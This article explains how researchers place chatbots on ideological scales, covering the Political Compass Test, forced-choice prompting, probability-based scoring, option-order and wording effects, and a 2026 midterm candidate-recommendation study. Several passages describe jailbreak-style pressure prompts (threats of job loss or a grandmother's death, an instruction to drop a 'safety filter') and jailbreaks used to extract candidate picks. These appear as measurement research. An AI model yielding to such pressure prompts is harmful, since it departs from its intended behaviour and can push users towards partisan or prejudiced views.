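# Scoring chatbot answers on ideological scales: how the method shapes the result

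## What it means to place a chatbot on an ideological scale

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers began to give it political questionnaires. Academics, newspapers and AI companies have since tested most of the well-known chatbots to place each one on an ideological scale, a line or plane with political labels such as left and right at its ends. A chatbot is a product built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write a reply to whatever a user types. The testers ask the model political questions, sort its answers into categories and add these up by a rule fixed beforehand. The public usually sees only a word or two of the result, such as "left-wing" or "neutral".

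### One question, from prompt to label

The procedure has five steps: questioning the chatbot, restricting its answer, sorting the answer into a category, checking the coders, and computing a position. Each step involves choices, and the proposition "The rich are too highly taxed" is a convenient example for illustrating them. It comes from the Political Compass Test (PCT), a web questionnaire of 62 propositions. The television producer Maxim Lott gives the test to the leading chatbots every day for his website Tracking AI.

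Lott puts the proposition inside a set of instructions, and the prompt is the whole text that the model receives. He chose his wording by trial, partly for neutrality and partly so that every chatbot would answer. Few people would ask a chatbot about tax in quite the wording he chose.

The model must use "the provided choices only", which are Strongly Disagree, Disagree, Agree and Strongly Agree. An instruction to pick one of the options on offer is a forced choice. It is one form of response standardisation, which is any step that makes answers comparable by restricting or recoding them. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed twelve earlier papers that gave the PCT to language models and found forced-choice prompts in ten. A model may still refuse to answer, or give a balanced answer, which presents more than one side and chooses none. Neither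 response fits the four options. After a refusal, Lott repeats the question up to ten times. If every attempt fails, he scores the last answer the model did give and notes the refusal, so a position dated today can rest partly on older replies.

A model may answer a PCT statement with "Disagree", as ChatGPT did in *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023). Lott has the model mark its choice in bold, so sorting the answer takes no judgement. The model may add two to five sentences of reasons, but these don't affect the PCT score. If the model wrote an essay on taxing the rich instead, a coder, either a person or another language model, would have to decide whether it agreed, disagreed or took no side. Coders make mistakes and differ with one another, so a study of free text needs a check that Lott can skip. Röttger and colleagues, for instance, labelled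 200 answers by hand to test the model that labelled the rest.

In the last step, the PCT's scoring rule adds up the answers, weighting some propositions more than others, and returns two coordinates between -10 and +10. For example, disagreeing that the rich pay too much tax counts towards the economic left. A coordinate of, say, -3 doesn't determine where "moderate" ends and "left-wing" begins, so someone still has to choose the label. Lott's summary for 2023 was that every major AI was economically left-wing and relatively libertarian on social matters.

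### The main instruments

An instrument is a complete test, comprising its questions or propositions (the items), answer options and scoring rule. The most common one in this literature is the Political Compass Test (PCT), which dates from 2001. On The Political Compass website, its makers say they found a single left-right line adequate for economics but misleading for social attitudes. Their example is France's National Front, which people call far right although its economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialists'. So they added a second axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. The 62 propositions cover six topics, including the economy (14 items), personal social values (18) and religion (5). Respondents pick one of four degrees of agreement or disagreement, with no neutral option.

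In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that anyone has substantially revised the test's items or scoring since 2001. Lott considers this a merit because a fixed test makes it easy to compare results over time. Debevc and colleagues consider it a weakness because some issues that divided people in 2001 no longer do, and the test omits newer disputes.

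A voting advice application is a website that compares a user's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat had 38 statements for the 2025 federal election. Users could agree, disagree, stay neutral or skip, and then saw a percentage match for each party. Germans used it 26 million times before that election and about 160 million times since 2002, according to *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025), a release from bpb, the federal civic education agency that runs it. When Hartmann and colleagues entered ChatGPT's answers into the 2021 version, the Greens came first at 72.4% and the Socialists second at 67.1%. To conclude from these matches that ChatGPT is "left-libertarian", a researcher also needs a view of where the German parties stand.

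Unlike the PCT, opinion surveys provide a population's answers for comparison. Some ask about policies, and others ask people to place themselves on a scale. Pew Research Center's *Small changes in survey scales can matter when measuring political ideology* discusses international questionnaires that typically use a seven-point scale from "extreme left" to "extreme right". Pew also publishes a 16-question typology quiz, which sorts Americans into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

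The newest family of methods uses no questionnaire. Testers give the model ordinary writing tasks, collect open-ended answers (free text without answer options) and sort them afterwards, often with a judge model (a language model that classifies the answers). For Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers combined 77 writing tasks, from analyses to social media posts, with 107 Swedish political issues. Six models produced just over 148,000 texts. The team classified each text as neutral, positive or negative towards the issue as worded, then compared the results with what the parties had said in the 2026 election campaign.

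AI companies' own tests are also of this type. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair approaching one topic from opposite sides. A judge model grades whether both prompts got equally helpful treatment. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which a judge model scores for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own. The first test produces a percentage for even-handedness, and the second produces a bias score from 0 to 1. Neither number places a model on a left-right scale, so a model can do well on both tests and still get a left-wing coordinate from the PCT.

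### Who uses the labels

Besides academics and developers, think tanks and newspapers run these tests. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with the PCT and Pew's typology quiz, and *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported a test by The Washington Post. Lott hopes his daily tracker will help people switch to chatbots that are less biased or closer to their own philosophy, and that developers will use it to correct their models.

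In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority compared chatbots with established voting advice applications to test how they advise voters, not to measure the chatbots' own political positions. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that the top recommendation was one of the same two parties in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot.

In the United States, a chatbot's ideological label can now cost its maker money. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed as "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Contracts must include these terms. A vendor that breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period can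 lose the contract and must then pay for the system's removal.

That December, the budget director provided the details in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and allowed them to ask vendors for the results and methods of their bias tests. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise. By May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) had set out the same requirements for the department's contracts.

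Neither the order nor the memo requires a particular test. Vought gives only one example of a method, testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which resembles Anthropic's design. Merve Hickok (2026), writing for the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The objection has some force, because the five steps leave many choices to whoever runs the test.

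### Random variation, and which version of the model

A language model writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, and the software then picks one. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most likely candidate, so the same prompt should produce the same reply. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less likely candidates, so the same prompt may produce "Agree" on one run and "Disagree" on another, even if nothing else has changed.

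Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero in their own experiments. Of the twelve earlier papers they reviewed, eight did not report such settings, and six of those very likely ran each prompt once at a default above zero. Readers of those six papers cannot tell how much a second run would have differed. The Brookings team collected three answers to every question and kept the most frequent, which, as they acknowledge, hides inconsistency. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, varied its answer on 42.5% of the questions. A second live tracker, Trakkr's *Political bias in AI*, shows this kind of variation by plotting each model as a cloud of results instead of a point.

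Repetition and a temperature of zero deal with only one source of variation. Debevc and colleagues separate two. Let C be a model's coordinate on one axis and s the exact form of the prompt, including its wording, language and order of options. Then

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term is the average spread of results when the prompt stays the same. The second is the spread between the average results for each prompt. A tester who sends one prompt a thousand times can measure the spread for that prompt, but not the spread between prompts.

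The version of the model being tested also matters. Most large studies use the developer interface, or API, through which a program sends text straight to the model. The consumer product usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first word, and may add a memory of earlier chats or access to web search. Anthropic reports that its system prompt can substantially change political answers, and API customers don't have to use it. In Anthropic's own comparison, Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them, which the company lists as a possible influence on its results.

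The Brookings team used the chat window, as an ordinary user would, with a new chat for each question and memory off where possible. The Post used the API, and an Anthropic spokesperson objected that the newspaper's test did not reflect how most people use the company's products. A headline about "ChatGPT" may therefore describe the underlying model under conditions that few ChatGPT users encounter.

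### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeated measurements agree, as when a bathroom scale shows 71 kilograms five mornings in a row. Reliability also includes agreement between coders, because two people who sort the same essay are measuring the same thing twice. Validity is how far a score measures what people say it measures. Using the scale's reading as a measure of fitness is a problem of validity, and weighing more often will not fix it.

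A chatbot test can produce a reliable score that doesn't reflect the model's political views. Debevc and colleagues rotate the answer options so that no position in the list has an advantage. A model that guesses or always picks the first option therefore averages (0, 0), the centre of the Political Compass Test (PCT), each time it is tested. It would be wrong to call that model centrist, because its answers have nothing to do with the propositions. A model that agrees with everything can drift towards an edge of the chart, because agreement carries a political direction on the PCT. Even for a model that does respond to content, the centre is only the middle of a questionnaire from 2001, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to treat it as the average view of any present-day public.

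### Whether there is an opinion to measure

Surveys of people assume that respondents had views before the interview, though pollsters seldom state this. Question wording and format affect the answers, and Pew has shown that even small changes to a scale can matter. Still, all of a respondent's answers come from one person with one set of views, so a pollster can treat these effects as error in measuring something real.

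That assumption is open to doubt for a language model. Different requests may bring out different positions without the model having an underlying view that its answers could misreport. Röttger and colleagues therefore write of opinions "manifested in" models and avoid saying that models have them. They cite an argument by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that a chatbot is better understood as a role-player, able to produce many characters, than as a single persona. On that account, a questionnaire measures the views of whichever character the prompt elicited.

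Röttger and colleagues themselves give a good reply to this. The role-player account was written with raw models in mind, which have only been trained to continue text. Companies train their models further before release, and this post-training rewards some kinds of answer over others. It gives a model default positions, which appear when a user has not asked for anything in particular. Because these defaults reach millions of people, they are worth measuring whether or not we call them opinions.

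However, the reply creates a problem for the PCT. Anthropic has trained Claude to discuss contested issues without taking a side, so on many items the intended default is a balanced answer. A forced choice then records what the model does after the tester has pressed it to depart from that default. Röttger and colleagues consider it unjustified to draw conclusions from a side that a model would not have picked unprompted, and they seem right about this.

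Experiments can test how firm the defaults are. When Röttger and colleagues tested models from 2023, the models gave the same response to some propositions whatever the prompt, but on others, changing the prompt was more like drawing again from a range of opinions. They recommended that testers limit their claims to the settings they had tested, and thought it plausible that later models would be more consistent.

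Work from November 2026 still finds that results depend strongly on the prompt. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which covers 11 models and 16 languages, found that the measured neutral point shifted with the language of the prompt on all 14 topics. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares models with human participants in several countries. In all six comparisons, adding verbal labels to the ends of a scale moved the divide between political groups in the models' answers towards the human pattern. The labels did not restore the spread of views found among people, and the order of presentation still affected the result.

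## How restricting the answer format changes the result

Testers vary widely in how much they restrict a chatbot's answer. The mildest method is to list the options but let the model ignore them. Testers can also require the model to pick one, require it to reply with only the option's label, or add a threat. In the most restrictive method, they ignore the written reply and read the probability the model gives each option.

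### Lists, demands and threats

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested how much each kind of pressure matters. They gave all 62 PCT propositions to ten models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, using five prompts. The first prompt only listed the options. The second added "Only answer with the label", and the third also required the model to pick one of the four options. The fourth added that the tester would otherwise lose their job, and the fifth that the tester's grandmother would also die. These threats imitate a type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) that exploits a model's training to avoid harm.

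A valid answer picks exactly one option. When the prompt only listed the options, both versions of GPT-4 and one of the two versions of GPT-3.5 gave no valid answers. The other version of GPT-3.5 gave one valid answer in 62 attempts. Llama 2 gave valid answers 6.5% to 45.2% of the time, depending on its size. The highest rate for any model was 75.8%, from a version of Mistral 7B.

Röttger and colleagues note that the finding about the GPT models matches a 2023 blog post, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand. The finding mattered because all twelve earlier PCT papers had tested some version of GPT-3.5, and seven had tested nothing else. Ten of the twelve forced the model to choose an answer, often without reporting the exact prompt. Some presented forcing a choice as a way to reveal the model's "inherent biases",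 while others did it only to get answers that fitted the test.

Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers and found that 95 stressed the model's inability to express an opinion. The model argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. So a forced choice mostly replaces balanced answers, and sometimes replaces an argument for one side that a reader could have classified without forcing.

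More pressure did not always produce more answers. Llama 2 complied with the plain demands but stopped answering once the prompt contained a threat. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the four forcing prompts, while GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time under each, and the older version of Mistral 7B always did. These differences make it hard to compare models. Using one prompt for all of them leaves some without a score, and if the tester adapts the prompt to each model, a difference in scores may come from the prompts.

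Pressure can also change which side a model picks. Debevc and colleagues put various introductions before the PCT propositions, and one told the model to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter". In their chat test, this introduction moved the social coordinate towards the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), average agreement rose by 1.32 for a proposition about racial superiority and by 1.20 for one about astrology. These were among the largest shifts, so they are not typical. Still, a model that agrees more with both propositions under the same instruction is probably going along with whatever it reads, and I would not call that evidence of an inherent bias.

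### The same propositions in free text

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options. They had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write about each proposition in ten settings, such as a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing with the proposition, disagreeing or neither. The prompts still required a clear stance, so the comparison shows the effect of the multiple-choice format but not much about how models answer when they may stay neutral.

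GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them under most of the free-text prompts. Mistral 7B did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. On economic items, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral 7B's went from left to right. On social items, 84.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69.2% of Mistral 7B's went from authoritarian to libertarian.

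The answers reversed between formats on about a third of the test, but we can't tell from the experiment which format distorted them. The models may have tended to tick "agree", or to disagree in essays. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers read 200 texts themselves and classified 79% as disagreement. Both models date from 2023, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current products.

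### Reading probabilities instead of text

Suppose the four options carry the labels A to D, and P(A) is the probability that A is the first token (word or word fragment) of the reply. A tester can then compute a share for option A:

p(A) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)]

The other three shares follow in the same way. Dividing by the sum makes the shares add up to 1, which is why researchers call the step renormalisation. Debevc and colleagues do the equivalent with the model's raw scores for the four labels, then use the resulting shares to compute the average coordinate.

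The division discards every other way in which the reply could have begun. Imagine a model that starts with "As" 90% of the time, as in "As an AI, I have no opinion". The labels have the remaining 10% between them: 1% for A, 6% for B, 2% for C and 1% for D. After renormalisation, B has a share of 60%. A second model that never hedges and starts with B 60% of the time can get exactly the same four shares. The discarded probability is

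1 − [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)]

which is 0.9 for the first model and 0 for the second. If a study leaves this number out, its readers cannot distinguish a model that nearly always declines from one that readily disagrees.

The numbers are invented, but *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), which uses yes/no questions, describes discarding this kind of first token and gives "As" as its example.

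Some developers reveal only the 20 most likely first tokens, so an answer option can be missing from the list. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the probability left over after the 20 tokens equally among the missing options, capping each share at the probability of the least likely option on the list. The tester then rescales the options' probabilities to sum to 1. If no option is on the list, every option gets an equal share. On the PCT, this last rule would score a model that was about to decline as if it were choosing at random.

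Reading probabilities avoids the randomness of sampling a single answer and shows whether a model was nearly certain or almost evenly split. Setting the temperature to zero hides that difference. When Debevc and colleagues lowered the temperature for their four largest models, the total variation in the coordinates stayed roughly the same, but more of it came from small changes to the prompt.

Reading probabilities also depends on what developers disclose. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface gave the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but nothing comparable was available for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or the reasoning models in that study. Studies that read probabilities therefore tend to use models that anyone can download, such as the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models used by Debevc and colleagues, rather than the best-known chatbots.

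### When the first token and the written answer differ

First-token scoring assumes that the model's most likely label is also the answer it would write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open models with 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys. They compared the label that had the highest first-token probability to the choice in the full written answer, which a trained classifier identified with 99% accuracy. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

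Refusals explain part of the gap, since the smallest Llama 2 declined about half of the questions in its written answers. A considerable part remained after the researchers accounted for refusals. Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the gap in five of the six models.

Adding a sample answer to clarify the format usually made things worse. For the largest Llama 2, the letter in the sample determined most of the "opinions" recorded by the first-token method. The model chose C about 85% of the time when the prompt contained a dummy question followed by "Answer: C", compared with 32.1% under the strict instruction without an example.

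Knowledge tests can help show which way of reading a model's answer is better because their questions, unlike opinion questions, have correct answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Gemma 7B scored 50.8% when the researchers used its written answers and 30.2% when they used its first tokens. A version of Mistral 7B scored almost the same both ways, at 53.6% and 53.2%. All four models tested scored at least slightly higher with written answers, which suggests that the first token reflects a model's answer less faithfully than the written text does, for models of that generation.

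*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two faults in reading a model's answer from its first token. The model may open with a sentence instead of a label, or the token "A" may be the first word of a sentence rather than a choice of option A. The paper proposes prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening of the model's reply so that a label is the natural continuation. This is sensible for an exam, but for a political question it amounts to a stronger forced choice, because a reply that already begins with "My answer is" leaves little room to decline.

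### Option order, labels and the habit of agreeing

Language models may prefer an option for reasons unrelated to what it says. Wang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models favoured the option labelled A or changed their answers when the order changed. Position and label are separate causes, as a model may prefer whatever comes first or may prefer the letter A wherever it stands. The rotation that Debevc and colleagues use deals with both, because it averages the results of four arrangements:

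| Arrangement | First and last option shown | Choice if the model always takes the first line | Choice if the model always takes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A: Strongly disagree … D: Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Wording reversed | A: Strongly agree … D: Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Labels reversed | D: Strongly disagree … A: Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
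| Both reversed | D: Strongly agree … A: Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

Either habit produces "Strongly disagree" twice and "Strongly agree" twice, so its effect cancels out. With the original arrangement alone, a habit of taking the first line would move the social coordinate by more than four points. The problem persists in newer models. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models, and the arrangement had a statistically significant effect on both axes in all but the smallest.

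A forced choice can hide how little a model's answers depend on the propositions. The most likely answers of the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, pointed in the left-libertarian direction half of the time, which is exactly the rate expected from a model that ignores the propositions. But it chose one of the two "strongly" options on almost 80% of the items, so a reader who saw only a few of these answers could easily think the model was opinionated.

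Agreement bias, which survey researchers call acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Rearranging the options doesn't remove it, because the model is responding to the word "agree" and not to an option's position or letter. Its effect on the score depends on the test. Debevc and colleagues count nine economic items on the PCT where agreement counts towards one side and nine where it counts towards the other, so a general habit of agreeing largely cancels out there. The social items split 12 to 31, so on that axis the same habit shows up in the score as a political position.

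One check is to reverse the propositions. Röttger and colleagues report in their review that when Hartmann and colleagues did this in 2023, ChatGPT stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant but scored considerably closer to the centre. Another check is to add open-ended answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) does this because its five-point agreement scale, chosen to make conditions easy to compare, may suffer from agreement bias.

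Some models lean towards no rather than yes. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had models vote on Swiss referendums and found two that voted No on 83–94% of them, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Barmettler attributes this to an aversion to change, which is plausible because a No usually keeps the law as it is. Because models differ in this way, a tester cannot correct for agreement by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

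### Answering first and classifying afterwards

A compromise is to let the model write freely and ask it to choose an option only at the end. Debevc and colleagues compared this with direct multiple choice. In their chat version, the model first wrote an answer to the proposition. The researchers then added a short cue, such as "Final answer key:", and read the probabilities the model then gave the four answer labels. They tested the Qwen models this way both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

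Compared with direct multiple choice, standard chat moved the coordinates 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards the libertarian end. Chat with thinking moved them 1.91 and 1.54 points in the same directions. These numbers need caution because only 12 prompts per model were the same in both versions of the test, and the uncertainty intervals for standard chat include zero.

In a much larger matched comparison of the two Qwen modes, which also included prompts that assigned the model a political role, the thinking mode scored only 0.33 points further left, with no consistent shift on the social axis. Its results depended less on the prompt, with coordinates scattered over about half the area. But the two modes also ran at different temperatures and with different length limits, so the reasoning may not be the only cause.

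The two main experiments do not support a general rule such as "free text makes models look more moderate". On economic items, the older models tested by Röttger and colleagues scored further right when they answered in free text, whereas the newer models tested by Debevc and colleagues scored further left in chat, if they moved at all. Both groups found a libertarian shift on social items. The experiments used different models and procedures, so I don't think anyone can yet convert a multiple-choice score into a free-text score by adding a constant.

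The final label in the chat version usually matched the text. When the model's answer contained an explicit stance such as "Strongly disagree", the label agreed with it in 95.0% of cases, though in only 75.3% for the smallest model. The procedure loosens the forced choice but still has no neutral category, so a balanced essay must be labelled as some degree of agreement or disagreement.

### Grok, GPT and the 2026 midterms

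On October 21, 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the research and design studio Convovo gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 a forced choice. The prompt asked whom to vote for in a particular race, told the model to name one candidate, and added "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Both models ran through the API with web search turned on. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), citing a TechCrunch story, reports that Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%.

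The percentages leave out the answers that named no major-party candidate. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, went through Convovo's public data, which cover 479 races with three answers per model and race:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Chose the favoured party | 1,082 Democrats | 952 Republicans |
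| Favoured party, share of major-party choices | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Favoured party, share of all answers | 75.3% | 66.2% |

Even when the prompt forbade hedging, more than a fifth of the answers were refusals. Including them lowers the main figures considerably, but the two models still differ sharply.

The contrast also depended on the search tool. At TechCrunch's request, Convovo's head Tapan Parikh, a professor at Cornell University, reran 30 races without search and gave the models the candidates' names. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, chose one Republican and declined five times, according to Bot Mutiny. Grok declined 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. In a later run of all 479 races, 林 reports, Grok refused all three times in 441 races and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches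 for and finds. That fits the results, but the new prompt changed two things at once by removing search and supplying the names and parties. Grok's requests also contained about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method, telling TechCrunch that ChatGPT is objective by default and that the study had used a developer interface (API) with a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation". The spokesperson said the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Convovo itself had found that both companies' consumer apps declined to answer the question.

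OpenAI's reply describes ordinary use well. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who asked ChatGPT about the midterms in their own accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Other chatbots may recommend candidates more readily. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates to voters. But OpenAI's reply doesn't explain why GPT chose Democrats so consistently when it did choose. Companies also build their own products on the API. Parikh later used simple jailbreaks to get recommendations from the consumer apps, and these largely matched his API results.

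### The case for forced choice

Forced choice remains popular because it gives the model the same options as a human respondent, so researchers can compare its answers with those of parties or voters. It also takes relatively little computing power. In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues needed 18,600 readings of option probabilities for one set of 300 prompt variants, and they were able to repeat this in 14 languages. They limited their chat version to English, partly because generating a full text for every proposition takes far more computing power.

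Giving models the same answer options makes their results less comparable than it seems, because one model might have answered anyway while another answers only under pressure. Even the ranking of models may change with the format. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Mistral 7B had the highest bias score of the tested models on ambiguous multiple-choice questions (16.4%) and the lowest in free text (1.4%). The score fell mainly because the model refused more often, and the model that classified the texts sometimes labeled answers "unknown" too readily. The study measured gender stereotypes, not ideology, but political rankings face the same risk.

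One defence of forced choice is that it could reveal a lean that balanced answers hide, since a model that has learned to present both sides may still favour one of them. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) offers some support. For questions that set China against another side, the researchers first read the models' preferences directly from the option probabilities, then had seven models explain their reasoning in one or two sentences before choosing A or B. The favoured side stayed the same in six of the seven, and the seventh was close to neutral both times, so these preferences were not just produced by reading the first token's probabilities. But both versions required a choice between two options, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would have written without that requirement.

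*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) rejects forced choice for much the same reason as Röttger and colleagues, and proposes instead to observe how a model reacts over several turns of conversation. *POW* (2025) tries to uncover hidden positions on the PCT by asking about the propositions indirectly, and says this leads to fewer refusals than asking directly. If a model really has a lean, methods like these should find it too.

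A hidden lean is credible for GPT in the Convovo test, because its preference persisted when web search was removed. The case is much weaker for Grok, because most of its choices turned into refusals. Even if a model has a hidden lean, it may not reach users in the form the test suggests. In the ChatGPT accounts that the Algorithms+Elections Project examined, turning memory on shifted answers by 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, for both Democrats and Republicans. The shift came mainly from what the answers emphasised. An API test cannot detect this shift if it starts every conversation without a history and asks only for a name.

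## How the wording of the question changes the result

Three kinds of change in a question's wording can alter the result. The first is a paraphrase, which is meant to keep the meaning, such as asking for the model's "view" on military aid to Ukraine instead of its "opinion". The second is the use of one side's vocabulary, such as "the Kiev regime" instead of "the Ukrainian government". The third comes from using templates, which are sentences with a gap for the topic, because the tester has to find a phrase for the war that fits every gap. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) used "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" as a neutral phrase, but people who read such prompts tended to see them as siding against Russia.

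Only differences between paraphrases are pure measurement noise. If two questions mean the same thing, a model with a settled position should answer both alike, and a tester can reduce the error by averaging over many versions. Calling Ukraine's government "the Kiev regime" in a question about aid is different because it signals that the writer doubts the government's legitimacy and probably opposes the aid. A changed answer may then be a response to what the user said, as it would be between two people. Averaging helps little here because it combines answers to two different questions. A phrase in the prompt template can also convey an unintended political message. Because the phrase appears in every prompt, it can bias all the results in the same direction, even if they agree closely with one another.

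### Paraphrases

The best-known test of paraphrases is almost three years old. In January 2024 Röttger and colleagues gave the PCT to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with ten different opening questions, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "Give your verdict on the following proposition". Everything else stayed the same, including a forced-choice instruction with the threat that the tester would lose their job. The temperature was zero, so random sampling could not explain a difference between two versions. Some openings nevertheless produced results that were far apart:

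| Model | Opening | Economic coordinate | Social coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | How do you perceive … | -1.5 | -1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | State your opinion on … | -3.2 | -4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | What is your perspective on … | -3.6 | -5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How do you perceive … | -6.0 | -3.5 |

For both models, the two results lie about three points apart on the chart. Röttger and colleagues point out that this is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's chart for the 2020 election. This difference is less dramatic than it sounds, because the website put them within about three points of each other on axes that are 20 points long.

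Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant with all ten openings, so a study that reported only the quadrant would have got the same result with any of them. Comparisons between the models depend more on the wording. With "How do you perceive", Mistral scored 4.5 points further left than GPT-3.5. If one study had used "State your opinion" for GPT-3.5 and another had used "What is your perspective" for Mistral, the gap would have been only 0.4 points. A fixed correction for the word "perceive" wouldn't work because, of the two openings shown for each model, "perceive" gave the more left-wing score for Mistral and the less left-wing one for GPT-3.5.

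GPT-3.5 agreed under one opening of the prompt and disagreed under another on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Free-text answers were only slightly more consistent. Across the ten free-text settings, GPT-3.5 took both sides on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. Röttger and colleagues note that even this small improvement may only reflect the models' general tendency to disagree in free text.

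All ten versions of the question had answer options expressing a degree of agreement, so someone with a settled view would have had little reason to change sides, even if the openings are not perfect synonyms. A person can, for example, describe how they perceive a proposition without endorsing it. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that wording affects human answers too. They consider the models' instability clearly more extreme, although they did not test the ten versions on people.

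Newer studies also find that rewording changes individual results but mostly leaves a model's broad position the same. Debevc and colleagues ran each model through 300 combinations of prompt features and found that the phrasing of the instruction significantly affected the coordinates. Most of their models still scored as left-libertarian on average. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote for or against Dutch and Norwegian parliamentary motions. The researchers reordered clauses, replaced verbs with synonyms and made the wording more or less assertive. Smaller models sometimes switched their vote, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were highly stable, and the pattern of agreement between models and parties stayed the same across all the rewordings.

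GPT-3.5 looks unreliable in one study and steady in another. The two teams may have tested different versions, but the questions probably matter too. A motion proposes a concrete measure, whereas some PCT propositions are closer to slogans ("The freer the market, the freer the people") and leave more room for interpretation. If that is the reason, sensitivity to paraphrase depends on the combination of model and questionnaire, and a model that is stable on one questionnaire may not be stable on another.

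### Loaded terms

*Framing the Narrative* reports a large test of how recent models respond to politically loaded wording. Its dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten topics, including abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Not every topic applies in every country, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They asked questions with loaded terms or premises in two formats, a five-point agreement scale and free text of up to 50 words, and ran each of these prompts five times.

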